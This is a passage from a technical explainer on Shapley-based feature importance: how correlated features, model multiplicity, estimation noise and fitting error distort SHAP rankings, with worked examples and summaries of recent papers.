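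| SAGE | How much does it reduce this model's error? | −0.25 |
| Permutation importance | How much does the error grow if we scramble it? | 0 |
| Williamson and Feng's measure | How much would it help the best possible model? | 0 |

Someone auditing a model's behaviour needs the mean absolute attribution, usually in the marginal version. If a lender's model raises or lowers people's scores because of an irrelevant feature, this affects them whether or not the feature improves accuracy. A low SAGE value would therefore be a poor reason to leave that feature out of the audit.

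Shapley effects suit questions about uncertainty. Engineers often train a fast model to imitate a slow simulation, and want to know which uncertain inputs cause most of the variation in its output. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) recommends Shapley effects because they are easy to interpret, being positive and readable as percentages. It also warns that they can't separate interactions from dependence between the inputs.

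SAGE and permutation importance are better for finding which features a model needs to predict well, provided the analyst uses held-out data. Of the two, SAGE is better for finding features that make predictions worse. Training new models is worth the effort when deciding which data to collect, because the current model may not use information that a better one would.

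## Correlated features and features that wrongly score zero

Most of the measures above describe one trained model. When features are correlated, a second training run can produce a model with almost identical predictions but a different ranking of the features. Correlation also leaves some combinations of feature values out of the data, and the marginal version runs the model on them anyway. In extreme cases, a feature that the model depends on then gets an attribution of zero for every row.

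### Two answers for one model

For the earlier model $f = x_1$, where both features are standard normal with correlation 0.8, the marginal attributions are $x_1$ and 0, and the conditional ones are $x_1 - 0.4x_2$ and $0.4x_2$. A normal variable with mean zero has a mean absolute value of 0.80 times its standard deviation. Since $x_1 - 0.4x_2$ has a variance of $1 + 0.16 - 0.64 = 0.52$, the mean absolute attributions for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.80 and 0 with the marginal method, and about 0.58 and 0.32 with the conditional method.

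| Version | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.80 | 0 | How far does the function move predictions through this input? |
| Conditional | 0.58 | 0.32 | How far does learning this feature shift the expected prediction? |

An engineer who wants to delete the $x_2$ column needs the marginal Shapley value, while an auditor looking for a hidden dependence on $x_2$ needs the conditional one.

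Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate several meanings of "irrelevant" in *Null importance*. A feature may be irrelevant because a function does not depend on it, because it adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features, or because changing it in the world has no effect on the outcome. The first two meanings coincide if the outcome is an exact and reasonably smooth function of the features and no feature is determined by the others. Two identical columns break the second condition. A model can depend heavily on either of them, although neither adds information about the outcome once the other is known.

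### Models that predict alike

Three models output $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. If the correlation rises to 0.99, the predictions of the first two typically differ by only 0.14, against a standard deviation of 1, and the third model's prediction lies between them.

| Model | Marginal scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Conditional scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.80, 0 | 0.41, 0.39 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 0.80 | 0.39, 0.41 |
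| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40 |

As with two identical features, the marginal scores follow the function and the conditional scores follow the predictions for real rows.

Which function we get can be a matter of chance. Suppose the true outcome is $x_1$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and we fit a linear regression to $n$ rows. The difference between the two estimated coefficients then averages 1, with a variance of about

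$$\frac{2}{n(1 - r)},$$

where $r$ is the correlation. With 100 rows and $r = 0.99$, the irrelevant feature $x_2$ gets the larger coefficient, and so the larger marginal score, in about 24% of samples. At $r = 0.8$ this happens in fewer than one sample in a thousand. It also practically never happens at $r = 0.99$ if we have 10,000 rows. A strong correlation makes the ranking unreliable only when there is too little data to tell the features apart.

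Many different models can be equally accurate, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, trace the name to Leo Breiman's work in 2001 and see the effect as an opportunity to choose the simplest or fairest of the accurate models. It is a problem for anyone who reads a feature ranking as a fact about the data, because equally accurate models can rank the features differently.

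### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost and LightGBM, builds a model as a sum of trees, fitting each tree to the errors left by the previous ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that, when features are correlated, this process favours the one chosen early. If two features carry nearly the same signal, small numerical differences decide which one the first tree splits on. That tree removes part of the shared signal, so both features become less useful to later trees, but the one already used keeps a slight advantage. Over thousands of trees, the importance concentrates on that feature.

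They tested this on simulated data with 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. Features in the same group were correlated, and the outcome was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise, so the five features in a group mattered equally. They repeated each experiment 50 times with fresh data. They measured stability by the average rank correlation between the importance scores from different repetitions, where 1 means identical rankings. All the scores were mean absolute attributions in the marginal version.

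| Correlation within groups | Best of 30 tuned models | One model with about 15,000 trees | Average over 30 random seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

DASH, their own method, trains 200 models with random settings and discards the inaccurate ones. It then picks up to 30 that rely on different features and averages their attributions.

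All the figures are close to 1 because some groups matter far more than others, which makes most of the ranking easy. The top of the ranking was much less stable. At a correlation of 0.9, the best single model's five highest-ranked features overlapped by about 55% between repetitions, compared with 86% for DASH and 92% for averaging over seeds.

The large model is weaker evidence for the mechanism than Caraker and colleagues suggest, because some of its instability may come from overfitting. Its typical error was 0.73 at a correlation of 0.9, against 0.59 for DASH, and it was the least stable even with uncorrelated features. The best single model is a fairer comparison, since it predicted almost as well as DASH and still became less stable as the correlation rose. Caraker and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by varying the number of trees. The largest feature's share of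 its group's importance grew steadily as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independent models.

On real data, they kept the rows fixed and changed only the random seeds. For 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features, stability rose from 0.840 for the best single model to 0.924 with seed averaging and 0.964 with DASH. Simply averaging the most accurate models scored higher than DASH, at 0.976. For California house prices, with eight features and milder correlations, the best single model scored 0.969, and DASH's gain of 0.009 was not statistically significant.

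### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

In a companion paper, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can have three properties at once when features are interchangeable:

- Faithful: if one feature scores higher than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
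- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features, without ties.

The proof assumes that training can produce one model in which feature A scores above B and another in which B scores above A. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say A. If the ranking is stable, it also puts A first for the second model, but a faithful ranking would put B first there. The argument uses no special property of Shapley values, so it applies to any importance score.

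The result therefore depends entirely on the assumption, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee. In the regression example with 10,000 rows, $x_2$ practically never outranks $x_1$, even at a correlation of 0.99. Caraker and colleagues derive the assumption from symmetry. If two features play the same role in the data and the training algorithm treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank higher. Real features are rarely exactly symmetric, but they can be so close that the available data isn't enough to tell them apart. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

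They also point out that the theorem still applies to the conditional version when features have equal causal effects. This is correct but matters less than it seems to, because the theorem applies equally to every reversal, however small the difference in scores. In the table of three models, the conditional ranking of $x_1$ and $x_2$ does reverse, but their scores only change from 0.41 and 0.39 to 0.39 and 0.41.

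Their estimate of how badly boosting distorts the scores is less reliable than the theorem. Under idealised assumptions, the favoured feature's score should be $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ times that of an equally useful feature, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3. When they counted splits in XGBoost models, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees three levels deep and 1.9 for those six levels deep. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

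### Averaging over models

If a model's choice between correlated features is arbitrary, averaging over many independently trained models should cancel it. DASH averages the signed attributions row by row before taking absolute values. If all the models use the same background data, additivity makes these signed averages exactly the marginal attributions of a model that averages their predictions. For example, averaging the attributions of the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives those of $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, with a score of 0.40 for each feature.

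This remedy changes what we are explaining. If a lender uses the model $x_1$, an applicant's $x_2$ has no effect on the decision, and a score of 0.40 for $x_2$ would be wrong about that lender's model. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the averaged ranking alongside the ranking for the model in use, as a check on how far to trust the latter. If a feature ranks high in one model but its rank varies a lot between models, it probably belongs to a correlated group, and we should then report the group as a whole.

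Averaging reduces the randomness that comes from training, but not the randomness that comes from the data. One experiment crossed seven datasets with seven training seeds at a correlation of 0.9. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in the best single model's scores, and the choice of dataset for 38%. With DASH, the shares were 16% and 74%.

The number of models we need depends on how close two features are. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between their average scores and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that gap from one training run to the next. To put the two in the right order 95% of the time, we need about

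$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. If the gap is half of $\sigma$, 11 models are enough. If it is 0.15 of $\sigma$, we need about 120. For two features with equal average scores, no number is enough, and the honest report is a tie. Explaining one model repeatedly on resampled rows doesn't help. In simulations at a correlation of 0.9, pairs of correlated features changed order in 19% of comparisons with or without resampling, but in only 4% after averaging over 25 models.

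DASH took about 140 seconds per repetition in the simulations, 3.2 times as long as the usual workflow, which trains 30 models and picks one. Averaging over 30 seeds took longer, 234 seconds, because it calculates attributions for all 30 models, while DASH typically selects about 12. Seed averaging is much simpler to implement, and it was just as stable in the linear simulations. DASH did better when the outcome depended on curved relationships and interactions. At a correlation of 0.9, its stability was 0.887, compared with 0.857 for seed averaging and 0.811 for the best single model.

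Averaging over many models does not correct a bias that they all share. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulate an outcome $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$ with three further features that have no effect. The two real causes have a correlation of 0.5, while every other pair of features has a correlation of 0.8. Averaged over 1,000 random forests, the three irrelevant features came out as more important than the two causes. This happens because each irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, compared with 0.75 for each cause, so the best single split in a tree will tend to be on an irrelevant feature.

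Their importance score was the reduction in training error, not SHAP, but SHAP values for the same forests would also reflect splits on the wrong features. Fröhlich and colleagues propose changing the training instead. Before the algorithm evaluates a split on a feature, it reweights the rows so that this feature is no longer correlated with the others. Stronger reweighting separates causes from irrelevant features better, but it reduces the effective sample size and so makes the predictions less accurate.

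### A zero for every row

The unused feature in $f = x_1$ deserves its marginal score of zero. But a zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. Suppose the data consist of two equally common rows, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and a model returns

$$f(0,0) = 0, \quad f(1,1) = 1, \quad f(0,1) = 5, \quad f(1,0) = 4.$$

The last two combinations never occur, but the marginal version needs them. The mean prediction is 0.5. Knowing only $x_1$ gives an expected prediction of 2.5 for both rows, while knowing only $x_2$ gives 2 for the first row and 3 for the second. The attributions of $x_1$ are therefore

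$$\phi_1(0,0) = \tfrac12(2.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(0 - 2) = 0, \qquad \phi_1(1,1) = \tfrac12(2.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 3) = 0.$$

Yet changing $x_1$ alone raises the prediction by 4 for either row, from 0 to 4 or from 1 to 5. The size of this change doesn't affect the attributions, which would both still be zero with 1,001 and 1,000 in place of 5 and 4.

The zero does little harm here, because $x_2$ alone determines the prediction for both real rows and we could drop $x_1$ without losing anything. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a stronger example, in which the data lie on a ring in the plane. Many pairs of points on the ring have the same $x_2$ but different $x_1$, and the model's predictions for them differ, so no function of $x_2$ alone can reproduce the model. The marginal attribution of $x_1$ is nevertheless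 zero everywhere on the ring.

They found this function with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. On a grid of cells, attributions are weighted sums of the model's outputs, so requiring an attribution to be zero is a linear constraint. They imposed this constraint for every cell on the ring and maximised the difference between two predictions that would be equal if $x_1$ didn't matter. The function could take any values off the ring.

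Four rows are enough to reproduce the effect by hand. In the grid of predictions below, only the cells marked "data" occur, and they occur equally often.

| | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_1 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 2$ | 3 | 0 (data) | −3 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | −1 (data) | 0 | 1 (data) |
| $x_2 = 0$ | 3 | 0 (data) | −3 |

The mean prediction is 0. For the row $(2,1)$, knowing only $x_1$ gives an expected prediction of −1, because half of the background rows have $x_2 = 1$, where the model returns 1, and the other half lead to a corner, where it returns −3. Knowing only $x_2$ gives 0. The attribution of $x_1$ is therefore $\tfrac12(-1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 0$, and it is also zero for the other three rows. All the credit goes to $x_2$, which gets +1 for the row $(2,1)$ and −1 for the row $(0,1)$, even though these rows differ only in $x_1$.

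### Permuting the columns

At the corners of the grid, which never occur, the attributions of $x_1$ are 2 and −2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as the set of all combinations of values that the features take individually. They prove that if the function depends on a feature within this set, that feature has a nonzero marginal attribution somewhere in the set, and that the converse also holds.

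To apply this, an analyst shuffles each column of the data table independently and uses the shuffled table both as the background data and as the rows to explain. In the two-row example, all four combinations are then equally common and the mean prediction is 2.5. The attributions of $x_1$ become −1 for the two original rows and +1 for the two new ones, so its score rises from 0 to 1. In the four-row example, its score rises from 0 to 0.5.

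Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a result about small ones. Suppose the predictions lie between 0 and 1, the model has $n$ features, and a feature's mean absolute attribution on the shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$. Then some function that doesn't use the feature differs from the model by less than $n^2\varepsilon$ in mean squared error on the shuffled data.

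Shuffling makes the features independent, so the main effect and interactions that make up an attribution are uncorrelated. If $m_T$ is the component that involves the features in $T$, then

$$E[\phi_i^2] = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m_T)}{|T|^2} \ge \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{T \ni i} \mathrm{Var}(m_T).$$

The last sum is the mean squared change in the predictions when we average feature $i$ out. Since predictions lie between 0 and 1, $|\phi_i|$ is at most 1, so $\phi_i^2 \le |\phi_i|$ and the result follows. The two-row example shows that the factor $n^2$ in the first step can't be made smaller. There, the mean squared attribution of $x_1$ on the shuffled data is 1, and averaging $x_1$ out changes every prediction by 2, so the mean squared change is exactly $2^2 \cdot 1 = 4$.

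The bound based on the mean absolute attribution is weak in practice. A constant prediction of 1/2 differs from the model by at most 0.25 in squared error, so with 10 features the bound is useful only if the score is below 0.0025. With 100 features, the score has to be below 0.000025. The mean squared attribution gives a much tighter bound. If a feature's attributions are all about 0.01 in size and there are 10 features, the bound is 1 with absolute values but 0.01 with squares.

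Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the guarantee to Kernel SHAP, with an additional term for sampling error. They want to make a common practice safer, but don't recommend either version as a first choice for selecting features, because better methods exist. In the ten scientific studies they list, researchers mostly used the scores to pick top features for interpretation. A false zero is less likely to do damage there than when someone deletes the lowest-scoring features.

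A low score after shuffling guarantees that a feature can be removed, but a high score doesn't show that real predictions need it. In the two-row example, $x_1$ scores 1 entirely because of combinations that never occur. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) objects that SHAP already ignores how far the model has to extrapolate, and shuffling the explained rows as well adds to the problem.

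### How far the negative theorems reach

False zeros can also occur for single rows when every combination of values exists. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva built a series of such cases. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to a smallest possible set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. The following model shows the kind of conflict they describe. Its four rows are equally common, and its mean prediction is 1.5.

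| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, $x_1 = 1$ guarantees a prediction of 1 whatever $x_2$ is, yet $x_1$ gets a score of zero and $x_2$ gets all the credit.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) concludes from such conflicts that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining predictions. The paper discloses its rejection by NeurIPS and recommends reading the public reviews. Critics objected that the example models were not continuous. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) responds with regression models whose output can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. In these models, a relevant feature still gets a score of zero while an irrelevant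 one gets a nonzero score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the argument with more regression examples.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion is too broad. The attributions in the first row of the table explain why the prediction is 0.5 below the mean, not which features guarantee the prediction. Learning $x_1$ first lowers the expected prediction from 1.5 to 1, and learning $x_1$ after $x_2$ raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, so the two contributions cancel and $x_1$ scores zero. The conflict doesn't carry over to the averages, since the mean absolute attribution of $x_1$ over all four rows is 0.5. With independent features, the theorem on the extended support rules out a score of zero for any feature that the function uses. The critics still use Shapley values, and *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé,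 2025) proposes a new definition of SHAP scores that avoids the conflict.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result for every method that satisfies efficiency and, in an additive model, bases a feature's attribution only on that feature's own curve. The marginal version meets both conditions, but the conditional version fails the second when features are dependent. For example, it gives $x_2$ credit in $f = x_1$.

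A feature's attribution for one row may not reveal whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the prediction. If the model could be any of a rich class of functions, such as neural networks of reasonable size, no rule based on that attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. For example, in a model with a single feature, the attribution is $f(x)$ minus the mean prediction. We can give it any value by changing the function far away from $x$, without changing the slope at $x$. The same argument applies to whether the prediction responds to the feature at all.

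The guarantee fails in the worst case, and the problem also occurs in ordinary models. For the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with a normally distributed $a$, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign for the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, under a mild condition on the background data. For neural networks they trained on eight standard datasets of tables and images, SHAP predicted little better than chance whether raising or lowering a feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output.

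The theorem does not apply to linear models, because a feature's attribution and its distance from its mean together determine its coefficient. The theorem also concerns the attributions for only one row at a time. In a model without interactions, a dependence plot still shows a feature's slope, which no single attribution can show, because it plots the attributions across many rows.

For questions about one row, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model as many times as needed. This answers the question directly, without a theory of attribution. But when features are correlated, the altered rows should stay close to combinations that occur in practice.

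## How estimation error affects the scores

Most of the examples so far used exact attributions, but software often has to estimate them, and the model is itself an estimate from limited data. Both kinds of error increase the mean absolute attribution.

### Estimating an attribution

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so 20 features have about a million. With 100 background rows, the marginal version would run the model about 100 million times to explain one prediction.

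Permutation sampling replaces the full average with a random sample. To estimate the attribution of feature $i$ for row $x$, Štrumbelj and Kononenko proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random background row $b$.
2. Build a spliced row that takes feature $i$ and the features before it in the order from $x$, and the rest from $b$.
3. Build a second spliced row that differs only in taking feature $i$ from $b$ as well.
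4. Record the prediction for the first spliced row minus the prediction for the second.
5. Repeat this $m$ times and average the results.

For the patient with both symptoms in Model B, combining two orders with four kinds of background patient gives eight equally likely draws of Fever's contribution. Three of them are 80 and five are 0, so the average is 30, which is the exact attribution. The standard deviation of a single draw is 38.7. After $m$ draws the standard error is $38.7/\sqrt{m}$, or 3.9 points for 100 draws and 1.2 for 1,000.

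Small attributions are harder to estimate in relative terms. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) shows that the number of draws needed for a given percentage error grows with $1/\phi^2$, where $\phi$ is the attribution. To bring the standard error down to 10% of Fever's attribution, we need about 170 draws for the patient with both symptoms, where the attribution is 30, and 700 for the patient with only a fever, where it is 10.

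Pairing each order with its reverse can greatly reduce the error. Fever adds 20 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so one pair gives exactly 30 if we calculate each $v(S)$ exactly and sample only the orders. The same is true for any model whose interactions involve at most two features. Taking more draws for the features whose contributions vary most also helps. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, methods that did this converged fastest on a dataset with 280 features, many of which probably had little effect.

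Kernel SHAP samples coalitions instead of orders and fits a weighted linear regression to their values. If the regression included every coalition and used the right weights, its coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues add interaction terms to such a regression, but only those that can affect the Shapley values. With about 5,900 sampled coalitions on a health dataset with 79 features, their estimates had a mean squared error of 0.00006, compared with 0.0035 for permutation sampling.

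Tree ensembles need no sampled coalitions, because exact algorithms such as Tree SHAP exist for them.

### Noise raises the mean absolute score

Suppose an estimated attribution is $\hat\phi = \phi + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero. The noise then cancels in a signed average. If a feature's true attribution is zero for every row and the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the signed average over 1,000 rows will typically be within about 0.003 of zero. Absolute values don't cancel. For normal noise,

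$$E|\varepsilon| = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \cdot 0.1 \approx 0.08,$$

so the feature's expected score is 0.08 instead of 0. Explaining a million rows would give the same result, because each row adds 0.08 on average. The bias shrinks only if we estimate each attribution more precisely, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many draws per row.

The bias is largest for attributions near zero:

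| True attribution | Expected absolute value of the estimate | Upward bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | 0.202 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | less than 0.001 |

Noise therefore raises the scores of low-ranked features while leaving those of top-ranked features almost unchanged. It can also reorder features if some estimates are noisier than others. A feature whose true attributions are all zero, estimated with a noise level of 0.3, would score 0.24 and rank above a feature with precisely estimated attributions of 0.2.

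Rerunning the software won't reveal this bias, because the inflated score of 0.08, averaged over 1,000 rows, varies by only about 0.002 from run to run. Rankings for single rows vary more. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated Kernel SHAP runs ranked the leading feature first about 96–97% of the time on two datasets, but only 70% of the time on a third when sampling was random.

Squared attributions are easier to correct for noise than absolute values. The expected square of $\hat\phi$ is $\phi^2$ plus the variance of the noise, so we can estimate that variance and subtract it. The right correction for an absolute value depends on the unknown $\phi$.

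We can check how much the bias might matter by splitting each row's draws into two independent halves. We then multiply the estimate from one half by the sign of the estimate from the other, and average over the rows. On average, the result is at or below the true mean absolute attribution, and the usual score is at or above it. If the gap between them is large, we should take more draws.

Permutation sampling does not inflate the score of a feature that the model ignores, because the two spliced rows get the same prediction and every draw is exactly zero. Kernel SHAP can inflate it when the other features interact. The ignored feature may by chance appear more often in the sampled coalitions with high values, and the regression then assigns it a nonzero Shapley value.

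Permutation sampling inflates the scores of features whose contributions vary but nearly cancel. In the earlier four-row grid, $x_1$ has an exact attribution of zero for every row, although changing it often changes the prediction. With 100 draws per row, its expected score is about 0.14 instead of 0, compared with an exact score of 0.5 for $x_2$.

All of this assumes unbiased estimates. Kernel SHAP's estimates are only approximately unbiased, although *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) finds that variance accounts for most of their error. *ShaplEIG* (2026) notes that estimators commonly reduce variance by allowing some bias.

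With limited computing time, it may be better to explain fewer rows more precisely. In *φ-Table*, Kim and colleagues ranked features using 50, 100 or 300 explained rows and compared these rankings with one based on up to 600 rows. The rankings were already stable at the smaller sizes.

### Error bars and guaranteed bounds

An analyst can estimate the noise in each attribution by resampling the coalitions. In *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, Aanes (2026) adapts this idea to Kernel SHAP and never samples the same coalition twice. The sampling error therefore falls to zero once every coalition is in the sample, and the resampling method accounts for this.

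For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds that are certain to contain the exact attribution. The algorithm groups coalitions and passes ranges of numbers through the network, layer by layer, to limit how much adding the feature could change the value of any coalition in a group. It then narrows these limits by splitting groups into coalitions with and without some other feature, and weights each group by its share of the Shapley formula.

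In the fever example, adding Fever raises the expected score of the patient with both symptoms by 20 or 40, so Fever's attribution must lie between 20 and 40. Splitting the coalitions by whether Cough is known gives these two changes exactly, and since they have equal weight, the attribution is 30.

Boetius and colleagues obtained exact attributions for up to 25 features, while enumerating every coalition exhausted the graphics card's memory beyond 20. For a sonar dataset with 60 features, they found bounds within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds, but they couldn't find tight bounds for three datasets with fewer features.

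For a prediction of 90, a margin of ten per cent of the output allows an error of 9 points either way, which could give a small attribution the wrong sign. The guarantee carries over to averages, so if every attribution is within 9 points of its estimate, the mean absolute attribution is also within 9 points of its estimate.

A single Kernel SHAP run was much faster but did not show how large its error was. Repeating it 100 times to measure the error took 346 seconds on a mushroom dataset at the largest sample size that fitted in memory, while the exact calculation took 25 seconds.

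### Error from fitting the model

Exact attributions can still reflect errors in the model. Suppose an outcome doesn't depend on a standard normal feature $x$, and a linear regression estimates its coefficient with a standard error of 0.1. About 100 training rows would give this precision if the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The fitted coefficient $\hat\beta$ is rarely exactly zero, and the attributions are $\hat\beta x$. The expected score is

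$$E|\hat\beta| \cdot E|x| = 0.1\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{0.2}{\pi} \approx 0.064.$$

In one training sample out of 20, the score would exceed 0.156. Every row shares the same error in $\hat\beta$, so neither more draws nor more explained rows would reduce it. Four times as much training data would halve the expected score, and the signed average would still be zero.

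Whether 0.064 is wrong depends on what we want to describe. If a lender uses a model with $\hat\beta = 0.08$, the feature moves that model's predictions by 0.064 on average. If a scientist instead wants to describe the unknown regression function $\mu_0(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, the true average outcome for each combination of features, the correct score is zero.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines part of the fitting error without retraining. It keeps a tree's splits fixed and calculates how the attributions would change if a few more training rows with unknown outcomes landed in the tree's leaves. If 2 of a leaf's 6 rows belong to the class of interest, the leaf predicts 33%, and one more row would change that to 29% or 43%. In a leaf with 20 out of 60, one more row would keep the prediction between 33% and 34%. Each attribution is a weighted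 sum of the leaves' predictions, so the ranges for the leaves give a range for the attribution. These ranges leave out uncertainty about the splits, so they can understate the fitting error.

### Confidence intervals for the true relationship

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared attributions of $\mu_0$, using the marginal version. The obvious approach is to plug a fitted model into the formula and treat the result as an ordinary average. To see why this fails, take a single standard normal feature with a true coefficient of 1 and a fitted coefficient of 1.1. The true mean squared attribution is 1, but the plug-in estimate is

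$$1.1^2 = 1 + 2 \cdot 0.1 + 0.1^2 = 1.21.$$

Most of the bias, 0.2, is proportional to the error in the coefficient. An ordinary confidence interval allows only for the random choice of the $n$ rows in the average, which causes an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bias would be negligible in comparison only if the model's error shrank faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is generally impossible even if we know the form of the true function.

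Separate data with known outcomes can remove most of the bias. In the example, the residuals $y - 1.1x$ show that the fitted slope is too steep. Multiplying each residual by $2 \cdot 1.1x$ and averaging gives $2.2 \cdot (1 - 1.1) = -0.22$ in expectation. Adding this to 1.21 gives 0.99, which leaves an error of 0.01, the square of the error in the coefficient.

With several features, Whitehouse and colleagues need two corrections. They estimate the attributions as a function of the features, so one correction compares this function with the attributions that the fitted model implies. The other uses the model's prediction errors, weighted to account for the difference between spliced and real rows. They average the corrected result over pairs of rows, where one row is explained and the other is the background.

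After these corrections, the error in the estimated attributions only has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ for scores that use squared attributions. With 10,000 rows, ignoring constants, this means an error below 0.1 instead of 0.01. The fitted model and the correction weights must also be accurate enough.

Mean absolute values are harder to correct for estimation error because the correction depends on the slope of the function we are averaging, and the slope of $|\phi|$ jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. The slope of $\phi^2$ is $2\phi$, which changes gradually. If the true coefficient is 0.05 and the fitted one is −0.05, the correction for $|\phi|$ uses the wrong sign and turns a true score of 0.04 into −0.04. We can't assume that attributions stay away from zero, because a feature may be irrelevant for many rows.

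Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function

$$|\phi|\,\tanh(\lambda|\phi|),$$

where $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1. With $\lambda = 10$, an attribution of 0.3 counts as 0.299, while one of 0.01 counts as only 0.001. As the sample grows, $\lambda$ has to increase fast enough for the smoothing to stop affecting the score, but slowly enough for the correction to keep working. If the attributions don't pile up close to zero, it should grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ and slower than $n^{1/2}$. Attributions of exactly zero cause no difficulty here. The estimated attributions then need an error that shrinks faster than about $n^{-3/8}$. With 10,000 rows, this is roughly 0.03, compared with 0.1 for squares.

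Under these conditions, a 95% confidence interval is the corrected estimate plus or minus $1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is an estimated standard deviation. For a completely irrelevant feature, the true standard deviation is zero and the usual theory does not apply. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore set a minimum for $\hat\sigma$, which keeps the interval valid but may make it too wide. The theory also requires that spliced rows could occur in the real data, so it excludes cases where one feature determines another.

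They didn't test how often the intervals contain the true score. In simulations, they tested a related method for learning the attributions themselves, on data with five features and a curved relationship. They trained neural networks on 500 to 20,000 rows and averaged the results over six random seeds.

| Method | Mean squared error, 500 rows | Mean squared error, 20,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, all rows used for both networks | 0.681 | 0.141 |
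| Uncorrected, half the rows used for each network | 1.745 | 0.288 |

The corrected method had less than half the error at both sizes, but some of the gain may come from training each network on twice as many rows. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the correction consistently improved accuracy in their experiments. This is encouraging for the estimated attributions, but we still don't know how large the sample must be for the confidence intervals to be reliable.

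### Reporting a ranking

A single measure of stability can give the wrong impression of a ranking. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares rankings of 47 features after retraining with different random seeds. Over the full ranking, the linear model was the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. Tree ensembles averaged 0.76 to 0.79 because their many near-zero features changed order between runs, but they had the most stable top five. Between different types of model, rank correlations were at least 0.83, yet their top-five lists typically shared only about three features.

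It is therefore better to report how often the leading features stay at the top, and to group features whose order is uncertain. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes a method for finding such groups from repeated runs, and reports consistent results with only a few runs. Repeated runs of the same explanation measure only part of the error, however. Each source needs its own check:

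| Source of error | What reduces it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled coalitions or orders | More draws per row | Increase the draws and see whether low scores fall |
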